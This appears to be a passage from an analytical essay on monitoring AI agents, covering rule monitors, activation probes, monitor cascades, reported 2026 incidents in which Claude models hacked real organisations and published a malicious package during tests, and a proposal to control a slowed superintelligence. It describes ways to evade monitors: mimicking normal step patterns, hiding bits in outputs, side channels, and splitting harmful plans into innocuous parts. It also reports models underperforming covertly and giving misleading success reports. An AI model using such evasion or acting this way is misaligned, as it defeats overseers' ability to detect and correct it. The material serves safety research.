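Backdoor Code had the monitor judge each program five times and used the majority verdict. Repeating the game with one judgement and then with a hundred would have shown how much extra computation helps. Carro and colleagues varied the number of AI judges in their debates and found no significant gain from using seven instead of three. Discussion among seven judges improved their accuracy when the judges were different models, but not when all seven were copies of the same one. This fits the earlier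 point that one model's repeated answers tend to share its mistakes.

A monitor could make better use of extra time by collecting new evidence. In another of Xu's experiments, nothing in the assistant's answer showed whether a leak had occurred. Monitors scored 50.4%, no better than guessing, when they tried to imagine how the assistant would have answered if the other customer's data had been different. They scored 90.0% when the system reran the request with different data and they compared the two answers.

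Even then, the monitor's accuracy depends on which parts of the answers it compares. An assistant's wording can change between runs for harmless reasons. Comparing only the detail the customer had asked for missed 98.6% of leaks elsewhere in the answer, while comparing everything wrongly flagged 75.7% of harmless answers.

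## Fast monitors on working AI agents

In the oversight games, play stopped until the monitor responded. Developers can also make a working agent wait, but an agent may take thousands of actions in one run, so the time and cost of checking them add up. Existing monitors range from rule sets, which take less than a millisecond per action, to language models, which read what the agent is about to do and take seconds.

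### Rules and state machines

Runtime verification checks a running program against an exactly stated rule. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) applies it to AI agents with a framework called AgenticRV. When an agent makes a tool call (a request to run a command, send a message or use another program), the framework holds the call and sends the relevant facts to one or more monitors. It releases the call only if the monitors permit it. One test rule allows an agent to repair a system only if approval came within the last six recorded steps and the agent saved a checkpoint within the last three.

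Holding a call takes very little time. A guarded call took 0.30 milliseconds with no monitor attached. One monitor added 0.28 milliseconds, and eight added 0.87. The monitors in this test answered immediately, so the figures exclude the time a real rule needs. But a rule like the one above only has to look up a few stored facts.

Ferrando also tried two monitors together on 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe. One checked the order of the steps, but relied on a yes-or-no label for whether a report contained a secret. The other read the report and checked its destination, but had no record of approvals. Each monitor alone let two unsafe calls through. Together they blocked all six unsafe calls and no safe ones. Ferrando chose the rules and the test cases to fit each other, so the perfect score is a poor guide to how well the monitors would work in ordinary use.

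A rule monitor can fail because it lacks a fact. Suppose a manager approves a report about incident A, and the agent sends one about incident B. If the monitor doesn't receive the incident numbers, it can't distinguish this from the permitted case. When Ferrando removed the numbers in a test, the unapproved report went out. Ferrando proves that a monitor can always answer correctly only if histories that need different answers give it different inputs.

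The gate also has to cover every way the agent can act. If an agent runs a helper script, the agent's log may show only the command that started it, not the files the script opened or the computers it contacted. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) therefore records the system calls (requests to the operating system) made by the agent and every program it starts. It then checks the recording against fixed rules, such as a ban on reading private keys. The rules caught four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs, and the recording did not significantly slow the agents.

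Rules like these are prohibitions, and by Schneider's theorem a monitor that works by halting a run can enforce only prohibitions. Somebody has to think of each rule in advance, whereas a state machine can be built from past runs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reduces every step of a run to a label such as "search", "edit" or "submit". The machine has one state for each label, and a link between two states if one label followed the other in past runs. For SWE-agent, a program that repairs software, 25 states were enough. Replaying a run through the machine takes 0.006 milliseconds.

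Cho and colleagues used this to detect agents stuck in loops, for instance editing the same program again and again. Their monitor raises an alarm when the cycle rate, a measure of repetition, passes a threshold.

| Cycle-rate threshold | Share of alarms that were right (precision) | Share of failures caught | Average point in the run at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 86.4% | 85.2% | 39% |
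| 0.842 | 90.5% | 65.3% | 47% |
| 0.917 | 95.6% | 38.9% | 63% |
| 0.957 | 100% | 11.3% | 59% |

The top row is less impressive than it looks because 84.3% of the runs failed, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have 84.3% precision and catch every failure. Out of 1,000 such runs, at the lowest threshold, the monitor would catch about 718 of the 843 failures, but it would also stop about 113 of the 157 successful runs.

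The highest threshold gave no false alarms, but the test included only about 63 successful runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 5%. On retail customer-service tasks, a similar monitor did slightly worse than picking runs at random.

All of these were ordinary failures, in which the agent got stuck or gave up, and none of the agents was trying to avoid the monitor. An agent that tried could easily do so, because the machine discards the content of each step. It counts an edit as "edit" whether the change repairs a program or sabotages it. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could pass by keeping the usual pattern of steps.

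### Reading a model's activations

A probe can take content into account and still be extremely fast. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. A simple probe turns them into a risk score,

*p* = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*)

where *x* is the list of activations at that token. The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

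The probe needs little compute because it reuses what the watched model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Unlike a rule or a state machine, a probe also lets a weak monitor use some of the stronger model's understanding of a text.

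The paper describes safeguards that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The probe scores an answer while the model is writing it, and one alarm blocks the rest of the answer. Anthropic averages the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd value does not stop an answer by mistake.

Google DeepMind has built probes for its Gemini models that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash at this task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probe they selected for further tests wrongly flagged more ordinary coding requests than Flash did (0.7% against 0.3%), but fewer harmless questions about cybersecurity (6.7% against 14.1%).

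Besides checking what users ask for and what the model answers, a probe can follow an agent's work step by step. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, tried to detect agents that claim success in their final reports when they had failed. For example, an agent that can't open a required file may use another source and not mention it. At each step, their probe computes a new score from the activations at the first step, when the model reads the task, and those at the latest few steps.

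On three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the probe was on average 8.6 percentage points more likely than the best language-model judge to score a random misleading run above a random honest one. When the probe's score was high, the system prompted the agent to check its claims against what it had done, which reduced misleading reports by 40.6%.

Xu and colleagues treat these reports as mismatches between what the model claimed and what it did, without assuming that the model meant to deceive. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that activations are much harder to manipulate than a model's output, but that argument is about a user trying to get past the probe. A model trying to hide something from a probe would be a harder test than any of these.

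### Language models that read actions

Language models can judge actions in context, for instance by comparing a command with the user's request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that works much like the Codex reviewer, except that the user has to decide after three refusals in a row.

Such a check takes far longer than a rule. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) timed each part of a system that searches computer logs for signs of intrusion. Simple detectors took 11 microseconds per event, while a small language model took 0.9 seconds per alert and Gemini 4 took 6.1 seconds.

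| Monitor | What it checks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| State machine (Cho and colleagues) | The labels of all steps in a run | 0.006 ms |
| Simple detectors (*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*) | One logged event | 0.011 ms |
| Rule framework with one monitor (Ferrando) | One tool call | 0.28 ms, plus the rule itself |
| Small language model (*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*) | One alert | 900 ms |
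| Gemini 4 (*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*) | One alert | 6,100 ms |

The slowest of these takes about a million times as long as the fastest, but even six seconds may be quick enough. The agents that broke into Hugging Face averaged one action every 22 seconds. A single agent working at that pace would take about 28% longer if it had to wait 6.1 seconds before each action. For many developers, the price of the checks is probably a bigger obstacle than the delay.

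### Cheap checks first

Developers reduce the cost of monitoring with a cascade, in which a cheap monitor checks everything and a better one checks only what the first flags as suspicious or uncertain. The intrusion-detection system used a cascade, and on an average day its simple detectors produced 4,732 signals from 422,509 events. The system combined these into 85 alerts for the language model, and passed on another 21 rare and severe signals without waiting for the model. Analysts received 42 to 47 alerts a day, of which two or three were false.

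Gemini 4 cost $0.76 a day in this arrangement. Sending it every event would have cost about $3,800 a day and, at 6.1 seconds per event, required 30 copies running around the clock.

A cascade can also reduce false stops. Suppose the two stages recognise shares *r*₁ and *r*₂ of harmful actions and wrongly flag shares *f*₁ and *f*₂ of harmless ones. If their errors are independent and an action is stopped only when both flag it, then

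recall = *r*₁*r*₂ and false stops = *f*₁*f*₂

A first-stage monitor that catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would stop 50,000 of every million harmless actions. Adding a second stage that also catches 95% but wrongly flags only 2% reduces these false stops to 1,000, but the share of harmful actions caught falls from 95% to about 90%. The second stage checks only the actions that the first one flags, so designers usually set the first to flag too much rather than too little.

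The calculation fails if both stages make the same mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that this tends to happen when they are the same model with different prompts, and calls such a pair "one detector with extra latency". If their mistakes were identical, the second stage would approve all 50,000 of the first stage's false stops.

Anthropic's misuse classifiers show how much compute a cascade can save. The first generation, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

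Anthropic then developed a more accurate classifier that reads both sides of a conversation. To make it affordable, the company first tried screening traffic with a smaller classifier that cost a third as much to run. The smaller classifier passed only about 10% of traffic to the larger one, but it still accounted for 77% of the total cost because it had to read everything. Anthropic replaced it with a probe that cost almost nothing to run and passed on about 5.5% of traffic. This cut the total cost of the two-classifier system by a factor of about eight.

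According to Anthropic, the resulting system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would have refused 0.05% of requests. That figure is only roughly comparable with the 0.38%, because the two come from different models and traffic samples. But the cheaper system was also more accurate in Anthropic's tests, partly because the probe's verdicts correlated less with the larger classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' verdicts did with each other. The system therefore combines both scores to judge a suspicious conversation, with slightly more weight on the probe's.

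Kramár and colleagues found something similar at Google. Their probe decided the clear cases alone and sent the rest, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. Errors rose again when Flash received more cases than at the best setting. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), even a small language model that was less accurate than the probe improved the results when combined with it. A second monitor can therefore help even if it isn't more intelligent, because it errs on different cases.

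### The test incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 bear on whether developers were mainly too slow to respond to AI agents' actions or failed to recognise what the agents were doing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems while taking hacking tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's usual safeguards were off because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them.

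In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The third, an unreleased research model, broke into one company's systems but stopped once it recognised that they were real.

The earliest of these three cases dated from April. Anthropic began looking on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and had found all three by the next day. In August it found a fourth, from January. Anthropic therefore detected the April case about three months after it happened, and the January case at least six months after. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during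 one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Most of those months passed because nobody was looking for this behaviour, so a faster monitor would have made no difference unless somebody had been running it. Anthropic later used a cascade to search about 481 million records of model activity. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four serious incidents and no others.

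A monitor would have had to act within minutes to prevent the harm. Opus 4.7 began attacking the real company at action 1,816 of 2,074, and started downloading all its users' email addresses at action 1,841. The runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so those 25 actions took between 7 and 25 minutes if the pace was steady. A language model that needs six seconds per check could easily have kept up, but it would also have had to recognise what was happening. PyPI's automatic security system removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, but by then 15 computers had run it.

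In September, Anthropic published an assessment of which monitors would have recognised the attacks. The table gives the share of each model's actions that two of these monitors would have flagged. Auto mode checks actions before they happen, while the offline monitor reads the record later.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Flagged only where the model described the harm |

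Anthropic thinks auto mode would have stopped Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7. It would probably have been much less reliable with the research model, because that model's attack looked like a normal exercise, which auto mode had instructions not to block.

The offline monitor failed with Mythos 5 because it accepted that model's reasoning, not because of speed. Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real. The monitor was an older Claude model instructed to look for sabotage and recklessness. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

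But hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not always work. The same monitor caught the research model only because that model noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. A developer could run two copies of the monitor, show the reasoning to only one, and investigate if either raises an alarm. That would double the computation and produce more false stops, but it would be a better use of spare computing power than running the same check twice as fast.

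Anthropic also has classifiers that block hacking in its public products, and these would have ended all three runs almost at once. Anthropic leaves them off for such tests because they react to the description of a hacking exercise in the instructions, so they would stop legitimate tests too. The company has since built monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment, and these reliably caught the behaviour in the recorded incidents. But attacks that Anthropic has already studied are easier to recognise, so the monitors' record on new incidents will matter more.

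These attacks at least consisted of actions that a monitor could block. An agent that deliberately does poor work may take no such action, and OpenAI found in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its monitors mostly missed a model's covertly poor work. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, agreed in an October 2026 review that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models had been low that July, but attributed this mainly to the models' still limited capabilities.

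## The proposal to run a superintelligence slowly under a faster, weaker overseer

Lester Leong proposes giving a monitor about a month to check each action by a superintelligence, whereas the monitors of working AI agents have a few seconds at best. Leong argues that if a superintelligence could act only about once a month, an AI of roughly today's ability could veto its catastrophic actions indefinitely, however intelligent the superintelligence was. This is probably the most explicit argument that a monitor's speed can make up for its lower intelligence, and Leong states the assumptions clearly enough for others to check.

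### Slow hardware

Leong first set out the idea in 2024, in a forum post called *Slowed ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). It starts from Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, which include many agents working together as well as speed and quality, and treats total intelligence as a product:

total intelligence = quality × speed × number of agents

Developers could then raise the quality of an AI, lower its speed by as much or more, and still control it. Leong imagines a plant that takes 30 to 40 years to produce a theory as good as Einstein's relativity, which took Einstein about ten. The delay would not make the theory any worse, and it would give people decades to check the plant's work.

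To make the slowness hard to undo, Leong suggested computing with processes that nobody can speed up past a certain limit, such as reactions between DNA molecules or enzymes. A reader replied that slowing down an ordinary computer would be easier. Leong agreed that this would be a good way to test the idea, but worried that a superintelligence already running on ordinary hardware would find it easier to escape to a faster machine. Slow hardware has a similar weakness, because Leong expected training to begin on fast conventional machines, where the AI would not be slow.

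The formula also overstates how much speed can make up for lower quality. Quality has no agreed unit, so it's unclear what half the quality at twice the speed would mean. In chess, where people can measure the trade-off, extra speed often makes up for much less lost quality than a one-for-one exchange would imply. Houdini 6 lost to Stockfish 18 even with a hundred times as much thinking time.

Slowing an AI to control it had some precedent. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) lists earlier proposals, including Bostrom's "stunting", which means running an AI on inferior hardware or giving it inferior data. Leong added the faster overseer and, in the discussion under the first post, proposed testing whether a weaker model in a fast environment could supervise a stronger one in a slow environment.

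### The finite game argument

In 2026 Leong turned this into a general claim, the finite game argument. By analogy, a guard watching a locked room with a genius inside will never think of most of the genius's escape plans, but every plan has to end at the room's one door or one window. If the genius could also dig through the floor or signal through an air vent, the guard's list of exits would be longer but still finite. Intelligence helps the genius find the best exit sooner, but it doesn't create new ones.

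Leong applies the same reasoning to the physical world. A "game board" consists of a few large-scale facts that matter to some goal, the kinds of action that can change those facts, and how the facts change. Leong conjectures that each board is finite and that there are finitely many relevant boards. Checking every path to catastrophe would then be a finite calculation, which a fast enough monitor could complete.

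Leong means this to hold even against AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no real computer can run. Even if AIXI chooses one of 50,000 possible outputs by reasoning the monitor can't reproduce, the monitor can check all 50,000, including the one AIXI chose.

The argument has eight numbered assumptions.

| | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A1 | A finite region of space with finite energy has a finite number of distinguishable states |
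| A2 | Any goal the AI could have can be described in finite language |
| A3 | The monitor can compute anything computable, given enough time |
| A4 | Known physics covers everything relevant to a large-scale catastrophe |
| A5 | The monitor controls the AI's interface with the outside world |
| A6 | The monitor has enough computation for each action, and the AI acts rarely enough for physical countermeasures |
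| A7 | The monitor can recognise paths that end in catastrophe |
| A8 | The monitor is approximately aligned, meaning that it roughly shares human aims |

A1 is well-established physics, but it contributes little because the Earth has far too many possible states for any computer to list. Leong instead relies on sorting those states into a few categories, such as "all humans dead" and "not all humans dead". Leong considers A4 and A6 the assumptions most likely to fail, along with A7 where the harm is subtle. The monitor is meant to prevent only recognisable catastrophes. Gradual manipulation of people's preferences or institutions would need other safeguards.

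A8 may look circular, since it requires a trustworthy AI to control an untrustworthy one. Leong replies that current models can already tell that a pathogen engineered to kill everyone is bad, and that the monitor needs little more moral judgement than that. This is a reasonable answer about values. But the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's belief that its surroundings were simulated failed on A7, because it misjudged the facts and not because it lacked good values.

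A6 contains two separate requirements. With *c* again for the monitor's computation per second and *a* for the AI's actions per second, they are

*c*/*a* ≥ the computation needed to check an action

1/*a* ≥ the time needed to intervene

The first condition depends only on the ratio of the two speeds. An AI that acted a billion times a second could meet it if the monitor were fast enough, but would leave only a nanosecond between actions for any physical response. Leong estimates that a software patch takes minutes, manufacturing a countermeasure takes days and coordinating institutions takes weeks. Leong therefore wants the AI to be slow in absolute terms, taking roughly one action a month, as well as slow relative to the monitor.

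### How far the monitor can look ahead

The amount of computation needed depends on what counts as one action. Leong's example is a 50-page mathematical proof. The AI could release it all at once, token by token (about 25,000 tokens, one every 100 seconds), or bit by bit (one every 1.3 seconds, or about two million in a month). Leong prefers single bits because each has only two possible values.

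To search exhaustively *n* bits ahead, the monitor must check 2ⁿ continuations. Leong gives it about 10¹⁸ operations per bit, and 2⁶⁰ is about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, so it can search the next 60 bits, or seven and a half characters of 8-bit text.

| Computation for one decision | Operations | Bits ahead | Characters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leong's figure | 10¹⁸ | 60 | 7.5 |
| Twice as fast | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 61 | 7.6 |
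| A thousand times as fast | 10²¹ | 70 | 8.7 |
| A million times as fast | 10²⁴ | 80 | 10 |
| Original speed, a whole month per bit | 2 × 10²⁴ | 81 | 10 |

Each doubling of the monitor's speed lets it check every possible message that is one bit longer. To cover all 34-character messages, it would have to check more continuations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Releasing the proof in tokens lets the monitor look slightly further ahead. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 seconds for each, it can look about four tokens ahead, or roughly three words. This covers about the same number of bits, but a token is usually a word or part of one, so the monitor wastes less of its search on meaningless strings of letters. It could look further ahead by searching only likely continuations, but the AI could then choose an unlikely one.

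Even these figures assume that checking a continuation takes a single operation. A small language model with a billion parameters needs about 10¹² operations to read 500 tokens. If the monitor needed that many operations to judge each continuation, it could check only a million per bit, enough to cover every possible continuation 20 bits long, or two and a half characters.

Smaller steps give the monitor two million points at which to stop the output instead of one. Leong correctly adds that each bit can carry at most one bit of a hidden plan, but the whole proof still contains two million bits. Even if the AI could freely choose only one bit in every thousand without spoiling the proof, it could hide 2,000 bits, or a message of 250 characters.

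Releasing the proof in small steps also makes it hard to leave enough clock time between steps to fix problems. If bits arrive every 1.3 seconds, nobody can apply a patch between bits. Slowing the output to one bit a month would make the proof take about 170,000 years. The monitor could pause the output whenever it detected something suspicious, but people would already have read the earlier bits.

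A simpler arrangement would be to hold back the proof until it is complete and then have the monitor examine it. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations to read 25,000 tokens, so at the monitor's speed, a month of computation would be enough for some 40 million readings. This calculation doesn't show whether the last million readings would find anything that the first hundred had missed, because that depends on how well the monitor understands the proof.

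### Listing outputs and judging them

A chess beginner can list every legal move a grandmaster could make, usually a few dozen, but will still lose because only the grandmaster knows what each move leads to.

The AIXI example has the same gap. Writing down 50,000 possible outputs is easy, but A7 requires the monitor to know which of them lead to catastrophe. Sorting the world into "all humans dead" and "not all humans dead" doesn't help much. Chess positions fall into just three categories (won, drawn and lost), but finding out which one a position belongs to can take a vast search.

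*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses chess to show that a finite problem can still be impossible in practice. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ possible positions, each with a correct verdict. A monitor that checked 10¹⁸ positions a second would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ years to check them all, more than 200 million times the age of the universe.

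The guard in Leong's example has an unusually easy judgement to make, because a genius climbing out of a window is obviously trying to escape. But Leong's superintelligence is supposed to send out something useful every month, such as a drug target or the design of a new material. Its overseer would have to decide which outputs to release, including some that only the superintelligence fully understands.

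### What the undecidability theorem rules out

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no perfect judge of this kind can exist, at any speed. Suppose a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), always correctly determined whether running a program *R* on an input *D* would harm humans. For any program *T* and input *I*, we could build a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then harms humans. The new program would do harm only if *T* eventually stops, so we could use Harm to determine whether *T* stops. But Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine this for every program (the undecidability of the halting problem), so Harm can't exist.

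Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, with the state of the world as its input. They conclude that no single procedure can contain it in every case.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that this is a theorem about arbitrary programs. The reply points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement. A program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is easy to predict, and engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. The reply also concedes that a particular program can be predictable in principle but too complex to predict in practice.

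The theorem also does not rule out a monitor that sometimes errs, or one that blocks some harmless outputs. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that an approximate procedure could have an arbitrarily small error rate above zero. Their definition of containment requires the monitor to allow everything harmless, but Leong's monitor can instead block whatever it fails to clear in time. It would then stop many harmless outputs, perhaps including the most original ones.

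Another answer is to consider only AIs that are certain to stop after a limited number of steps, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) do in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. If such an AI takes inputs of *L* bits, one can test all 2^*L* of them, so a computer could always determine whether the AI ever misbehaves, though doing so may be impractical. They note that checking a finite computer this way takes a much larger computer, which would itself take a still larger one to check.

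An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), suggests limiting the running time to something like 2⁸⁰ steps rather than 2^1,000,000. Leong's monitor could perform 2⁸⁰ operations in two to three weeks, but 2⁸⁰ is only the number of possible 80-bit inputs, and 80 bits is ten characters of text.

Melo and colleagues prefer to filter the AI's outputs. A judge examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default, which is very close to Leong's veto. They say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

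Gumbau Mezquita objects that finite limits help less than this suggests. Checking one fixed, finite system is possible but can be intractable, and no single procedure can check all finite systems. A monitor that examines only some inputs can also miss misbehavior, because there is always a modified system that behaves identically on those inputs and misbehaves on another.

These problems mainly affect someone who wants to certify an AI in advance. Leong's monitor needs to judge only the outputs the AI actually produces, and the AI waits for the verdict. But if an output is itself a program, the blind spot returns, because people may later run the program on inputs the monitor never tried.

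The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use as a comparison, shows how quickly the computation needed for checking can grow. It concerns very simple programs that start with a blank memory, write as many symbols as possible and then stop. In 2024 a group of volunteers proved that, among programs with five internal states that eventually stop, the longest-running takes 47,176,870 steps. With six states, the record when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote was more than 10^36,534 steps. A monitor could never finish running even this tiny program to see what it does. Finite limits therefore answer the logical objection, but checking can still take too much computation to be practical.

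### Objections to the veto

The best-known way to defeat a monitor that approves each action is to build a harmful plan out of harmless-looking parts. Leong concedes that this would work if the two sides ran at similar speeds. With a very large speed advantage, the monitor could read each part together with everything that came before. In Leong's example, a message that would authorise the release of strategic weapons reaches the US military's strategic command in pieces. The monitor could guess the last words before they arrived and have someone disable the launch mechanism.

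That example is easy because the message states its purpose. If a plan consisted of a better battery, a popular piece of software and a change to shipping schedules, there might be nothing in any of the three to show what the plan was for.

Leong's better reply is that the monitor could look for routes to catastrophe and close each one, without working out the AI's plan and whether or not the AI seems to be using that route. For example, a laboratory that screens orders for dangerous DNA guards against plans that nobody has detected. This is ordinary security work, and more time would help with it. But laboratories, power companies and governments would have to make most of the changes, at their own pace, and the monitor could close only the routes it had thought of.

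A commenter on Leong's argument suggested that a decisive last step might take effect at once, such as an electronic signal that launches nuclear missiles. Leong answers that the AI would have no access to the launch system and that every bit it produces would wait for approval. Leong says a single output that caused a catastrophe without earlier preparation is possible in theory but very unlikely. Requiring approval solves the timing problem, but it doesn't fully answer the commenter's other point, that the harm might depend on a final two-bit choice whose meaning comes from all the AI's earlier outputs, through a calculation too large for the monitor to trace.

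The AI might also communicate outside its official output, for instance by varying its power consumption or the timing of its replies. Leong treats this as a demanding but familiar engineering problem, with known remedies such as electromagnetic shielding and optical isolation. Anyone who received such a message would still have to act in the physical world, where others might notice. The official channel may be more dangerous, because people will read its messages and want to use them. The prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment escaped by giving "helpful advice", without a secret channel.

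Leong thinks people greatly exaggerate the risk that a superintelligence will discover physics its guards don't know about. Physicists have thoroughly tested their theories at the scales where pathogens, missiles and computers operate, and the open questions mostly concern extreme energies or distances. An AI would also need ordinary equipment for its first experiments, so the monitor could observe them.

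This argument is persuasive about physics, but an AI could surprise its guards without any new physics. Linux's developers patched a thousand-odd flaws in a single month, all of which experts had overlooked even though they obeyed known physical laws. Knowing the fundamental forces doesn't reveal the mistakes in a program or the arguments that would persuade a tired employee.

Finally, a developer that slows down its AI may lose to one that doesn't. Vinge argued in 1993 that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned* argues that an unsafe superintelligence is much easier to build than a controlled one and lies on the same technical path.

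Leong replies that a slow superintelligence would still be extremely valuable, because society takes years to absorb a major discovery. Leong also argues that a successful demonstration would give other developers a reason to copy it. A commenter doubted this, since AI companies probably believe they can find methods that are both faster and safe.

The second reply is that one safe superintelligence would be enough, because it could work out how to make others safe to run at full speed. Its most important output would then be a safety method designed by a system its operators do not trust. A subtly flawed method would look less obviously dangerous than a pathogen or a missile launch, and the flaw might not show until other developers had used the method. The monitor would have to judge whether the method was sound, which is far harder than the task A7 describes.

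### Can any general reasoner understand what a better one can?

All these replies assume that a monitor with enough time can come to understand what it needs to check. Leong calls this assumption the central crux and gives the strongest example against it, a chimpanzee with unlimited time trying to list all the ways humans might wipe out chimpanzees. The chimpanzee would surely miss the destruction of forests through economic policy, because it has no concept of economic policy, and it wouldn't know that its list was incomplete. Vinge's example of a sped-up dog supports the same conclusion.

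Leong answers that chimpanzees are not general intelligences, but leading AI models are. A general intelligence can do research, learn new concepts and extend what it can think about. On this view, the one major divide is between animal minds and general intelligences, and every general intelligence can eventually reach the same ideas.

The physicist David Deutsch has defended a similar view for years. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he rejects the suggestion that parts of reality might be beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. If the limit is speed or memory, people can overcome it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. Brains and computers are also universal, meaning that with enough time and memory, either can carry out any computation the other can. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch concluded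 that people and artificial general intelligences have the same range, since their hardware differs in relevant ways only in speed and memory.

Human history offers some support for the proposal. *Are Human Brains Universal* observes that people solve problems that chimpanzee society never will, but doubts that a much more intelligent AI could solve problems that human civilisation never will. People learned to do quantum mechanics even though their brains didn't evolve for it.

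The usual reply to Deutsch is that carrying out every step of a computation is different from understanding it. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that someone could build a giant computer that simulates a human being down to the smallest physical detail and still not understand the simulated person. Einstein's pencil helped him because he could read his notes and reason further with them.

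This difference matters a great deal for a monitor. A universal computer could run the superintelligence's own program on the operators' hardware. The operators would get the superintelligence's conclusions sooner, but they would have no better way to tell whether those conclusions were honest.

Deutsch's argument is also about what a mind could understand given unlimited time. In principle, a monitor could write out every possible explanation, shortest first, until it reached the right one. But there are 2⁸⁰⁰ strings of 100 characters, and the monitor would have to recognise the right explanation when it appeared. Leong accepts that the question is whether the monitor can understand something fast enough. Leong thinks a very large speed advantage plausibly makes this possible, but says this is unproven.

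Deutsch's argument may also not apply to the monitors Leong has in mind. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his view that human thinking is mainly choosing what to care about, rather than turning prompts into output. By that standard, a language model that follows its operators' instructions may not be generally intelligent.

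*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether there is a single threshold to cross. It argues that AI systems are likely to combine superhuman ability in some areas with surprising failures in others, even within the same field. A monitor could therefore pass most tests of general reasoning and still have a few gaps, which a capable opponent would have good reason to look for.

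Leong's last argument is that, given enough time, even chimpanzees solved the problem of competing with humans, by evolving into them. In fact, humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor. Humans also reached quantum theory because their ancestors' brains changed over six million years, not just because they had more time to think. Vinge allowed the same exception for the dog.

Leong would also let the monitor retrain itself between the AI's actions, which might well enable it to understand the AI. But a monitor that improves until it understands a superintelligence has nearly become one. The operators started with a weak monitor because they had no system that capable that they trusted, so they would need new evidence that they could trust the retrained one.

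### Looking for a ceiling

Leong proposes an experiment that could settle part of this dispute. Researchers would take two models with a large, known difference in ability and have the stronger one pursue a hidden strategy against opposition. The weaker one would try to identify the strategy while researchers increased its speed advantage. If its detection rate levelled off below 100%, there would be some strategies it could not detect at any speed.

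The StarCraft II games can't show this, because the built-in opponent never had to detect anything. A small speed advantage wouldn't be enough either. The table shows two hypothetical monitors that both catch 60% of hidden strategies when they run at the same speed as the AI they monitor. Each tenfold increase in speed halves the number of strategies the first monitor misses. The second monitor can never detect 15% of the strategies, but each tenfold increase cuts its other misses by four fifths.

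| Speed advantage | Recall with no ceiling | Recall with a ceiling of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 90% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 84.8% |
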